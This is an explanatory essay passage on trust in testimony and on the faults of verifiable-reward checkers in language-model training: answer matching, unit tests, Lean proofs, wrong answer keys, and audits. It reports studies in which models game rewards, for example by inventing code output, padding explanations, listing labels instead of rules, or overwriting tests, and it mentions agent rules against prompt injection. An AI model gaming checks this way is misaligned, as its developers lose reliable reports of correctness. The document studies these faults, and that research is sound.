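Hardwig's example of dependence among experts is a physics paper with 99 authors, based on an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. The team measured the lifetimes of charmed particles, which decay very quickly. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The experimenters then split into five geographic groups to analyze the data, measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that showed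 charm. One group spent about 60 person-years analyzing about a third of the data.

No one person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. The authors were all experimentalists, so none of them could revise the theory as the results might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Hardwig admitted that the case was extreme, but he found the same dependence wherever a researcher cites someone else's result as a premise.

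Hardwig saw two ways to describe what such a team knows. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the community and not to any individual member. He left the choice to his readers. Either way, the result rests partly on the physicists' trust in one another's work. Someone who accepted only what he had checked himself would have to reject the result, along with much of modern science.

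### Two speakers with the same record

An invented example helps distinguish these views. Vera and Tom live near a bridge, and each tells a passing driver that it is closed. The driver knows that each has been right in 95 of 100 earlier statements about local roads. Vera gives her address and says he can come back and complain if she is wrong. Tom is just as definite that the bridge is closed but says he will not take responsibility if he is wrong.

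A reductionist would start from the records and be 95% confident in either statement. Vera's offer might raise that figure, depending on how she earned her record. If she was answerable on all 100 occasions, her 95 correct statements already reflect any extra care she took. If she was never answerable before, the offer is new evidence that she has been careful this time. On the Staking View, too, the offer matters because it is evidence that her claim is true.

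An anti-reductionist would let the driver believe either Vera or Tom even without the records, unless Tom's refusal was a special reason to doubt him. It would be if he refused because he was unsure about the bridge, but if he merely dislikes visitors, he is as good a source as Vera. Hardwig's account gives a similar result. Each record is a reason to think that the speaker knows the roads, and the refusal would matter only if it suggested bad faith.

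An assurance theorist would say that Vera's word differs in kind from Tom's, because she gives the driver a reason by taking responsibility, while Tom gives him only evidence. Hinchman could add that ignoring Vera would slight her, but ignoring Tom would not slight him, because he hasn't invited the driver to trust him. But Tom's word is strong evidence, since 95 of his 100 statements were correct, even though he clearly intends the driver to believe it. This counts against Moran's claim that deliberate speech without an assurance would be no better than doctored evidence.

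Schmitt's distinction explains the case most convincingly. If the driver learns nothing new about Vera's care or honesty from her offer, he should be equally confident in both statements. He still has a practical reason to prefer hers. If the bridge turns out to be open, he can ask Vera why she said it was closed and expect an answer, while Tom has already declined to give one.

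## What an automatic check establishes and what it takes on trust

Like the driver at the bridge, a developer who scores answers with a checker has to rely on somebody's word. Rerunning the checker establishes only that the output matched the reference answer according to the program. Whether a matching output is right depends on choices people made before the program ran.

### The parts of a verifiable reward

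A verifiable reward, even for the pencil problem, has four parts besides the reference answer and the checker. The intended task is what the developer wants the model to learn, and the specification is the written version the model receives. An extraction step finds the answer in the model's response before the checker compares it with the reference answer. Extraction and comparison both run in an environment, which includes the software, data and hardware they depend on.

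| Part | In the pencil problem | Checked or vouched for |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | Learning school arithmetic | The developer vouches for it |
| Specification | The wording of the question | Its author vouches that it asks what the developer wants |
| Reference answer | 79 | A sceptic can check it by redoing the sum; until someone does, the compiler of the dataset vouches for it |
| Extraction | Taking the last number in the response | Anyone can rerun it, but its programmer vouches that the last number is the answer |
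| Checker | Comparing two numbers | Anyone can rerun it, but its programmer vouches for its definition of a match |
| Environment | The versions of the programming language and libraries | Anyone with the same versions can rerun it, but the developer vouches that training used those versions |

Extraction can go wrong even on a problem this simple. Under Lambert and colleagues' rule of taking the last number, a correct response that ends "so 79 pencils remain out of 84" fails, while a wrong one that ends "81 remain, not 79" passes. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the extraction method can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

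The environment matters most when the checker has to run something. In text-to-SQL tasks, the model translates a question into SQL, the standard database query language. The checker runs the model's query and a stored query on a sample database and compares the results. Suppose the question is how many customers in Spain placed an order this year, and the model's query leaves out the year. If the sample database contains only this year's orders, both queries return the same number and the model earns the reward. According to *Reward Blindness* (2026), rewards based on running queries have no effect on errors that leave the output unchanged. Its alternative, which looks for warning signs in the database, detected 45–60% of errors in meaning.

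*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and finds that explicit rules can give strong guarantees, but only if the rules, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its motion represent the task accurately. For example, if a rule requires a gripper to close within 25 centimetres of a table, a program can verify that the recorded distance is 10 centimetres, but not that the sensor measured it correctly. For that, the developer relies on whoever calibrated the sensor.

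A check also loses its value if the model can alter it. Gupta and Joshi list this access among the points where errors enter training, because a model that can overwrite its tests can pass them without solving the problem.

### Answer matching

A mathematics checker tests whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, as "2(x + 1)" and "2x + 2" do. A simple checker tidies the text, for example by removing spaces, and compares the strings. A more elaborate one may compare numerical values within a tolerance or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. What counts as a match is partly a choice. For example, a teacher who asked for a fraction in lowest terms would reject 2/4 even though it equals 1/2.

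In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured without human graders how often checkers reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was a false negative. Other changes, such as adding 1 to a number, made the answer wrong, so any acceptance was a false positive. Four checker configurations gave very different results on the equivalent rewrites.

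| Checker configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation (74.1% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Cascade of string, numerical and algebraic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation (50.3%) |

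The two configurations of Math-Verify, a library from the company Hugging Face, differ only in their settings, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Both accepted one half written in LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use for typesetting, but rejected it when a full stop followed. An earlier report of about 94% acceptance for one checker attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, but most of the failures Xin found would be easy to fix.

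The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite. In the remaining 12.7% of cases, it failed to parse the text and returned no verdict. Training software still has to assign a score when there is no verdict, and if it assigns 0, a correct answer gets the same score as if the cascade had rejected it.

The ranking depends on which answers Xin counted. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle, which favours the string normaliser. It rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions in the test, but these didn't count against it because it isn't meant to handle them. Xin also made up 2,000 of the reference answers. Without those, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the normaliser. The study is a single-author preprint, though Xin has released the code and individual verdicts for others to check.

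Xin also found a false positive that begins at an exact threshold. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, because it allows an error of up to 0.01% of the reference answer. The average acceptance rate of 16.0% doesn't reveal this threshold, and a developer whose problems all have small answers would never see the fault.

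Models produce some of Xin's rewrites more often than others, so these percentages are not error rates in training. Gupta and Joshi collect results from real outputs. In one study, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

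Another study in their survey examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were right. That figure is a share of rejections, so it depends on how often the model is right as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of right ones. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the checker rejects 90 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model gets only 100 right, the same checker makes 10 mistakes in 910 rejections, or about 1%.

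### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose a program should identify leap years, and its tests use 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three. It gets 1900 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The tests establish how the program behaves on three inputs, but that those inputs are enough is taken on the test author's word.

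The best-known measurement of this problem uses HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes it, each problem gives the model the function's name and inputs and a description of what it should do, and hidden tests decide whether the result is correct. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes every test. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

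pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. If a further test exposes one of the three as faulty, it falls to 1 − 28/45, or about 38%.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs. Its enlarged version of HumanEval detected a significant amount of wrong code that had previously gone unnoticed. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper's finding that expanding the tests 80-fold lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%.

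New inputs are useful only if someone knows the right outputs. One method, differential testing, runs the model's program and another program on the same input and compares the results. If the other program is a stored solution, the developer has to trust whoever wrote it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the EvalPlus paper found that 11% of HumanEval's own solutions were wrong.

A stricter test suite can therefore reject correct programs as well as wrong ones, so a failed test, like a passed one, is informative only to the extent that the test is sound. For MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 15.30% of a model's programs passed the original tests but failed extended ones. On inspection, only about half of such programs were actually wrong. They also cite work in which language models wrote new tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of those tests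 were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### Formal proofs

Formal proofs come closest to being checkable without trusting anyone. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check, and the part of Lean that checks each proof is called the kernel. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone else understands it.

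But the kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem in English. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and concluded that most defects arise in the translation from English into Lean. Some translations leave out part of the problem. For example, a question from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases in which equality holds. Several Lean versions ask only for the inequality, so a model can earn the full reward without finding the equality cases.

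Other translations turn a true claim into a false one. Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 is 0. One problem in the collection FormalMath defines M as the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. It claims that every member of M is also in N, which is true in ordinary arithmetic. For example, 2 is in M because a = 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2, and it is in N because b = 3 gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. In the Lean version, however, b² − 4b is never below 0, so every member of N is at least 5. This means 2 is not in N, and the claim is false. A model could therefore never earn a reward on this problem with a valid proof.

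A mistake can also make a problem trivial. One problem in the collection CombiBench concerns an infinite word that repeats every N letters and at no shorter distance. An early formal version required that the word not repeat at any distance less than N, including 0. Shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so no word could satisfy the condition. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, a model could prove the theorem without solving the problem. The maintainers have since corrected the error.

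Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests for such hazards on 13 released versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems. The tests produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample. Neither number gives an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems and one problem can trigger several findings. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the 398 proven faults. The tests flagged 199 uses of unproved axioms in that collection, which can let a model cite the claim it is supposed to prove.

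To test whether such faults matter, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two models had solved none of them before the corrections; afterwards, one solved 3 and the other solved 2. Errors in meaning are harder to detect automatically. On 92 problems with known labels, the language model GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. A person who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to vouch that the two versions agree.

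Translating each answer automatically carries the same risk. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that converts a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Sometimes a proof exposes the mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial because the formal version of the problem was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference.

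The surrounding software can also report success when the kernel hasn't checked the proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command called "apply?" could leave a gap in a proof. If another error then stopped the process at a certain point, Lean dropped the theorem without warning and the kernel never checked it. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but anyone who uses Lean for rewards still needs to know which version is running and what it accepts as a finished proof.

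### Wrong reference answers

A checker can work perfectly and still reward a wrong answer if the answer key is wrong. In an invented example, the task is to find how long two taps take to fill a tank together when one takes 3 hours alone and the other takes 6. In an hour they fill 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the tank, so the correct answer is 2 hours. But the person who wrote the answer key averaged the two times and stored 4.5, so the checker rewards 4.5 and rejects 2.

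Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 2, but the key lists 4.5. A model gives 16 answers, of which twelve are 2, three are 4.5 and one is 9. The checker reads every answer properly and compares each with the key. Under GRPO, the three answers of 4.5 each get an advantage of about +2.1, and the other thirteen each get about −0.5, whether they are 2 or 9. As with the mistyped answer to the pencil problem, rerunning the checker would not reveal the mistake. Twelve answers of 2 might prompt someone to recheck the key, although a model can also repeat the same error twelve times.

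Wrong labels are common even in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels in which people judged individual steps of 75,000 solutions. The dataset's developers mixed in quality-control questions and discarded labels from people who could not complete a task. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless report that about 20% of the labels are wrong, a figure they take from the DeepSeekMath paper. Anyone with enough mathematics could check one of these steps, but a developer who trains on an unchecked label is relying on the labeler.

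A reference answer can also be right but incomplete. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a dataset that earlier researchers had built from a model's supposedly wrong answers to math problems. They found that 8 answers in a sample of 20 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key contained only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to match equivalent answers.

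Zhu and Kang then asked the language model GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and removed any supposedly wrong answer that matched one on the list. This excluded 16.4% of the dataset. The figure is an estimate, because GPT-5 Pro could list a wrong answer, and Zhu and Kang accepted that they might discard some items unnecessarily. It is far below the 40% in their first sample, but that sample had only 20 items, too few for a precise estimate.

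They found more errors in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset. For each of 600 training items, one author proposed any correction needed, a second checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. Other counts differ widely. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) cites one study that found errors in 52% of BIRD's evaluation items and another that found them in 18.2% of a subset of training problems. It describes the second figure as a likely underestimate.

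Part of the difference comes from what counts as an error. In one corrected version of a smaller BIRD evaluation set, experts changed only the stored queries, in 16.1% of items, and deliberately left errors in the questions and background facts. Ties are one cause of wrong queries. If a question asks which player scored the most goals and two players are tied, a stored query that returns only the top row will name just one of them, and the checker will reject a query that names both.

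Zhu and Kang argue that faults in checkers are often fixable engineering problems, while wrong labels are a persistent bottleneck. Xin's results support the point about checkers, since one change to how a checker handles full stops corrects every future comparison. Correcting a wrong label usually requires someone to reread the question, and BIRD shows how much work that can take.

### Replaying a reward before training

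Some verifiable rewards check whether a model followed a policy, without using a reference answer. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used such rewards to try to make agents resist prompt injection. Agents are models that act through tools such as email or a bank account, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of three simulated settings: banking, travel and office work. A compiler then used a language model to turn the policies into rules that block or allow each action.

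The reward for a run has the form

r = u − λv

where u is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 otherwise, v is the number of actions the rules would block, and λ sets the penalty for each one. In practice, Yu counted a run as a good example only if the agent completed the task and the rules would have blocked nothing. The rules give the same verdict on the same run every time. As Yu puts it, such a reward is "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent", where a predicate is a condition that a rule tests.

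Yu therefore recommends a test before training. The developer lets the untrained model attempt the tasks, replays its successful runs through the rules and looks for blocked actions that the user had requested. The rules flagged 71 of 570 successful training runs as violations, and in 26 of those, the blocked action was the one the user had requested. For example, one rule blocked a payment because the account number appeared in a bill the user had asked the agent to pay, not in the user's own message.

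A rule for calendar events required the user's messages to contain one of twelve words or phrases that suggest a request, such as "change" or "schedule". It blocked a legitimate action because the user had written "add an event", which contains none of them. If the user had asked for any change at all, the rule could also allow an event that an attacker had requested. Yu trained with the rules unchanged, so the 26 legitimate runs did not count as good examples.

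Replaying successful runs takes little effort, but it reveals only false negatives, and only on actions that the untrained model happens to take. It also relies on the benchmark's test of success and on someone's judgement of what the user requested. To find false positives, somebody has to examine accepted outputs too. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes such an audit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the checkers that rewarded another model for finding counterexamples to mathematical claims. An author with graduate-level training independently judged 177 of the rewarded model's outputs, and agreed with 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. That is a 2% error rate among acceptances, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The estimate also depends on one person's mathematical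 judgement.

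## What training does with a check's mistakes

If 2% of the answers a checker accepts are wrong, those errors can be harmless in training or ruin the model, depending on whether the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, whatever the answers look like. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, combine the two cases in one formula:

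average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

where the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes the constant a. What remains is the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index.

For example, if a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, J is 0.7. When half the answers are right, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so the overall average is 0.45. Right answers are then 0.35 above the average and wrong ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect checker the distance would be 0.5, so the checker's mistakes have multiplied it by J.

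GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, include this step in an idealised model of training. If p is the share of wrong answers, then in its simplest form

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning:

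- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. The model ends up as accurate as it would with a perfect checker but takes longer, roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.
- If J is zero, a wrong answer is as likely to earn the reward as a right one, and accuracy does not systematically change.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones, and accuracy falls towards zero.

The model must give a right answer at least occasionally, because otherwise training has nothing to strengthen.

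Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python while randomly corrupting its rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi describe another study with consistent results, in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, making J 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. When they flipped the rewards on 50% of questions, making J zero, the model did not learn.

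Other results fit less well. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was 0.4. Elsewhere, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this conflict to the training set-up, which had a fixed length and penalized drift from the starting model. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, final accuracy under such a penalty depends on J, so a longer run would not necessarily close the gap.

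Random rewards, for which J is exactly zero, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a rising score is weak evidence that a checker is sound if the model may have seen the test.

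### False positives and false negatives at equal J

Two checkers can have the same J but make different kinds of mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues found that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most mistakes were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. False positives lowered the score more, though the difference is small. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on school arithmetic in which random false negatives did more damage.

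The standard deviation in Rad and colleagues' equation may explain both results. A checker that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has the same J, 0.3, as a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of right ones. If only 10% of the model's answers are right, the first checker accepts 63% of all answers and the second accepts 13%. The standard deviations are 0.48 and 0.34, so J / σ is 0.62 for the first and 0.89 for the second, and the model learns more slowly from the first, which has more false positives. If 90% of the answers are right, the two values of J / σ swap, and false negatives slow learning more. A weak model on hard programming problems is closer to the 10% case, and a competent model on school arithmetic is closer to the 90% case.

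A developer who knows a and b can undo the distortion on average by replacing each reward r with (r − a) / J. In the earlier example, an accepted answer would get about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14, so right answers would average 1 and wrong ones 0. The smaller J is, the more this division magnifies random variation. GRPO's rescaling would cancel the correction if it came first, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after the rescaling.

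They offer a second correction that needs only the false negative rate, b. They estimate it by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. The false positive rate is harder to estimate, because someone has to find the wrong answers among those the checker accepted. Both corrections assume the error rates are the same for every question. On the wrong reference answers that Zhu and Kang studied, the second correction failed even with the true error rates.

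### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as its format. a and b stay the same throughout training when errors are random, but they can change when errors are systematic, because the model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers the error.

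Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the right answer, 79.637. They added one fault at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. Both models began at about 20% accuracy. The researchers also scored every output with the perfect checker, so they could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

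Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. When the checker rejected right answers in a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and then caught up. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. The arithmetic still improved, but a developer who wanted readable English answers would have lost them.

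Systematic false positives caused a lasting loss of accuracy. In one set of runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

The effects differed because the model did different things alongside each word. It opened with "Certainly" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Once nearly every output contained the word, nearly every output earned the reward, so training no longer pushed the model to improve its arithmetic. With "python", the model wrote some code and then made up the result of running it. In one example it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. At the start, an honest attempt at the sum earned the reward about one time in five, while an output containing "python" earned it every time. Training therefore reinforced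 the code with invented results and weakened the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage a perfect checker would give to outputs containing the trigger. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than the rest. Among three-word phrases that were common at the start, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one tended to produce a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive value could also spread, because they became more common along with correct answers. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly faded before they did harm.

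The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out. If a checker's only fault is to accept wrong answers that contain a certain word, and 1% of wrong answers contain it, J starts at 0.99. If training spreads the word to every answer, a rises to 1 and J falls to zero. A lower starting rate is not always safer. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, whether too high or too low, and accuracy levelled off. When the checker accepted such answers on only one side, the false positive rate at the start was lower but the models ended up worse. They suggest that the one-sided fault steadily pushed the models towards overestimates or underestimates.

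These experiments covered one arithmetic task and faults that the researchers inserted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a loophole in the task itself. The model saw examples of trains, some going east, and had to find the rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the model's output gave each train the right label. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed each train's label instead of stating a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks.

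Helff and colleagues did not find the shortcut in models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training. Those models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so the comparison alone cannot show that the rewards caused the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi provide better evidence from a training run. The checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, while a stricter checker kept the gap near zero.

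Not every false positive spreads this way. In another experiment in their survey, weak unit tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward, but wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems did not fall. What the model has learned before also matters. In a task where models could overwrite the tests, two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers then trained six models on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those examples contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

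### Checkers with one faulty stage

Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a way to predict the damage before training. Their task was to explain why a program allows or blocks a software agent's actions. The program applies a list of rules to ten features of each request, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features determine each decision. An explanation's true score is high if it cites those features and no others.

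They then built versions of the scoring program, each with a fault at one stage, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each for 150 steps. The model's true score on unseen rule lists was 0.731 before this training.

| Checker | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875 and 0.840 (two runs) |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature as cited or not cited 5% of the time | 0.821 |
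| Noisy, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall | Does not penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

Under the sufficiency checker, the model learned to pad its explanations. If three features are enough to determine a decision, they are still enough when five irrelevant ones are added. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

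The decision-only checker failed differently, because the model almost always named the right decision. The answers within most groups therefore earned identical rewards, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated checker gave many wrong scores, but it usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues propose measuring how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. This needs only prepared explanations of known quality, not a trained model. The decision-only checker got 50.4% of comparisons wrong, no better than chance, while the sufficiency checker got 20.8% wrong. They also record whether a checker tends to score too high or too low. In the main experiments, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking.

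Despite that ratio, the 30% random noise did about as much total damage as the sufficiency checker, although it misranked more explanations. The size of the sufficiency checker's damage is uncertain. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and models, the checker did harm in all ten runs, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the main experiments. They tested several possible causes of the difference, and none accounted for it.

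### How reward can rise while correctness falls

These researchers could see the damage because they had a perfect checker running alongside the faulty one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask what a developer can learn without one. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, so every accepted answer is either correct or an accepted error. The share of all answers that are correct is then

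correct = acceptance rate × (1 − share of accepted answers that are errors)

Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.7 while the error rate among accepted answers grows from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward rises by 40%, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This share falls whenever the higher error rate removes more correct answers than the higher acceptance rate adds.

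Moya and colleagues identify two forces behind a growing share of accepted errors. First, accepted errors earn full reward, so they contribute more to each update when they are more common among accepted answers. Second, correct answers and accepted errors have features in common. For instance, correct programs handle the test cases more often than rejected programs do, and programs that have memorised the test cases may handle them most reliably. An update that favours handling the test cases can then help the memorising programs more than the correct ones. This second force can also work in the opposite direction and limit the errors.

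In a simplified simulation, the effect of training on correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were errors at the start. When the share was 10%, correctness improved. At 30%, it improved at first and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. The reward rose in all three cases.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, spot the problem in the logs, even if they contain every question, answer, reward and update. The leap-year program from earlier, which passed its tests by checking only divisibility by 4, illustrates the argument. It is correct if the developer needs it only for dates between 1901 and 2099, but it is an accepted error if the developer also needs it for 1900.

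The proof compares two training runs that differ only in which of these is true. It assumes that both runs have the same questions, checker, starting model and training procedure, and that neither the training nor the monitoring uses any information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. It also gives both runs the same random choices. The steps are:

1. At the start, the two records are identical.
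2. If the records are identical up to some step, both runs choose the same question next, and the model gives the same answer.
3. The checker's verdict depends only on the question and the answer, so both answers get the same reward.
4. Both runs therefore make the same update and add the same entry to their records.
5. By repeating steps 2 to 4, the records stay identical throughout training.
6. A monitor that reads only the record must reach the same conclusion in both runs. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong in the run without errors, and if it stays silent, it is wrong in the run with them.

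A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still cannot reliably tell from the record which ones. For any accepted answer, the record is compatible with the answer being either correct or wrong, so any method of guessing will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. An automatic adjustment based on the record also cannot guarantee fewer errors without reducing correct answers. The record would look the same if the correct and wrong answers were swapped, and the adjustment would then suppress the correct ones.

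The proof's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it does show that some remedies, such as collecting more verdicts from the same checker or limiting how far the model may move from its starting point, cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. These limits apply only to methods that must work no matter which answers are correct. Someone who knows from outside the record that 1900 was not a leap year, and that the developer needs that date, can read the program and see the mistake.

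### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits that label accepted answers as correct or wrong. They then compute two directions in which to change the model's parameters. One raises the acceptance rate, as ordinary training does, and the other makes the errors found by the audits less likely. The second direction could also suppress correct answers, because the same parameters produce both, so they remove the part of it that would change the acceptance rate. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, any probability that the remaining part takes from errors goes to correct answers.

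The guarantee holds if the audits cover all the errors the model makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards them. It also assumes exact calculations and infinitely small updates, so Moya and colleagues tested the method on a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced an error that the checker accepted. The model had first trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% answers that the checker would reject.

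After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. When each accepted answer had only a one-in-four chance of being audited, the figure was still 95.2%. Partial audits can therefore be enough, but this task was unusually favourable because it had one obvious kind of error and a program could label every answer perfectly.

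### Who supplies the audit labels

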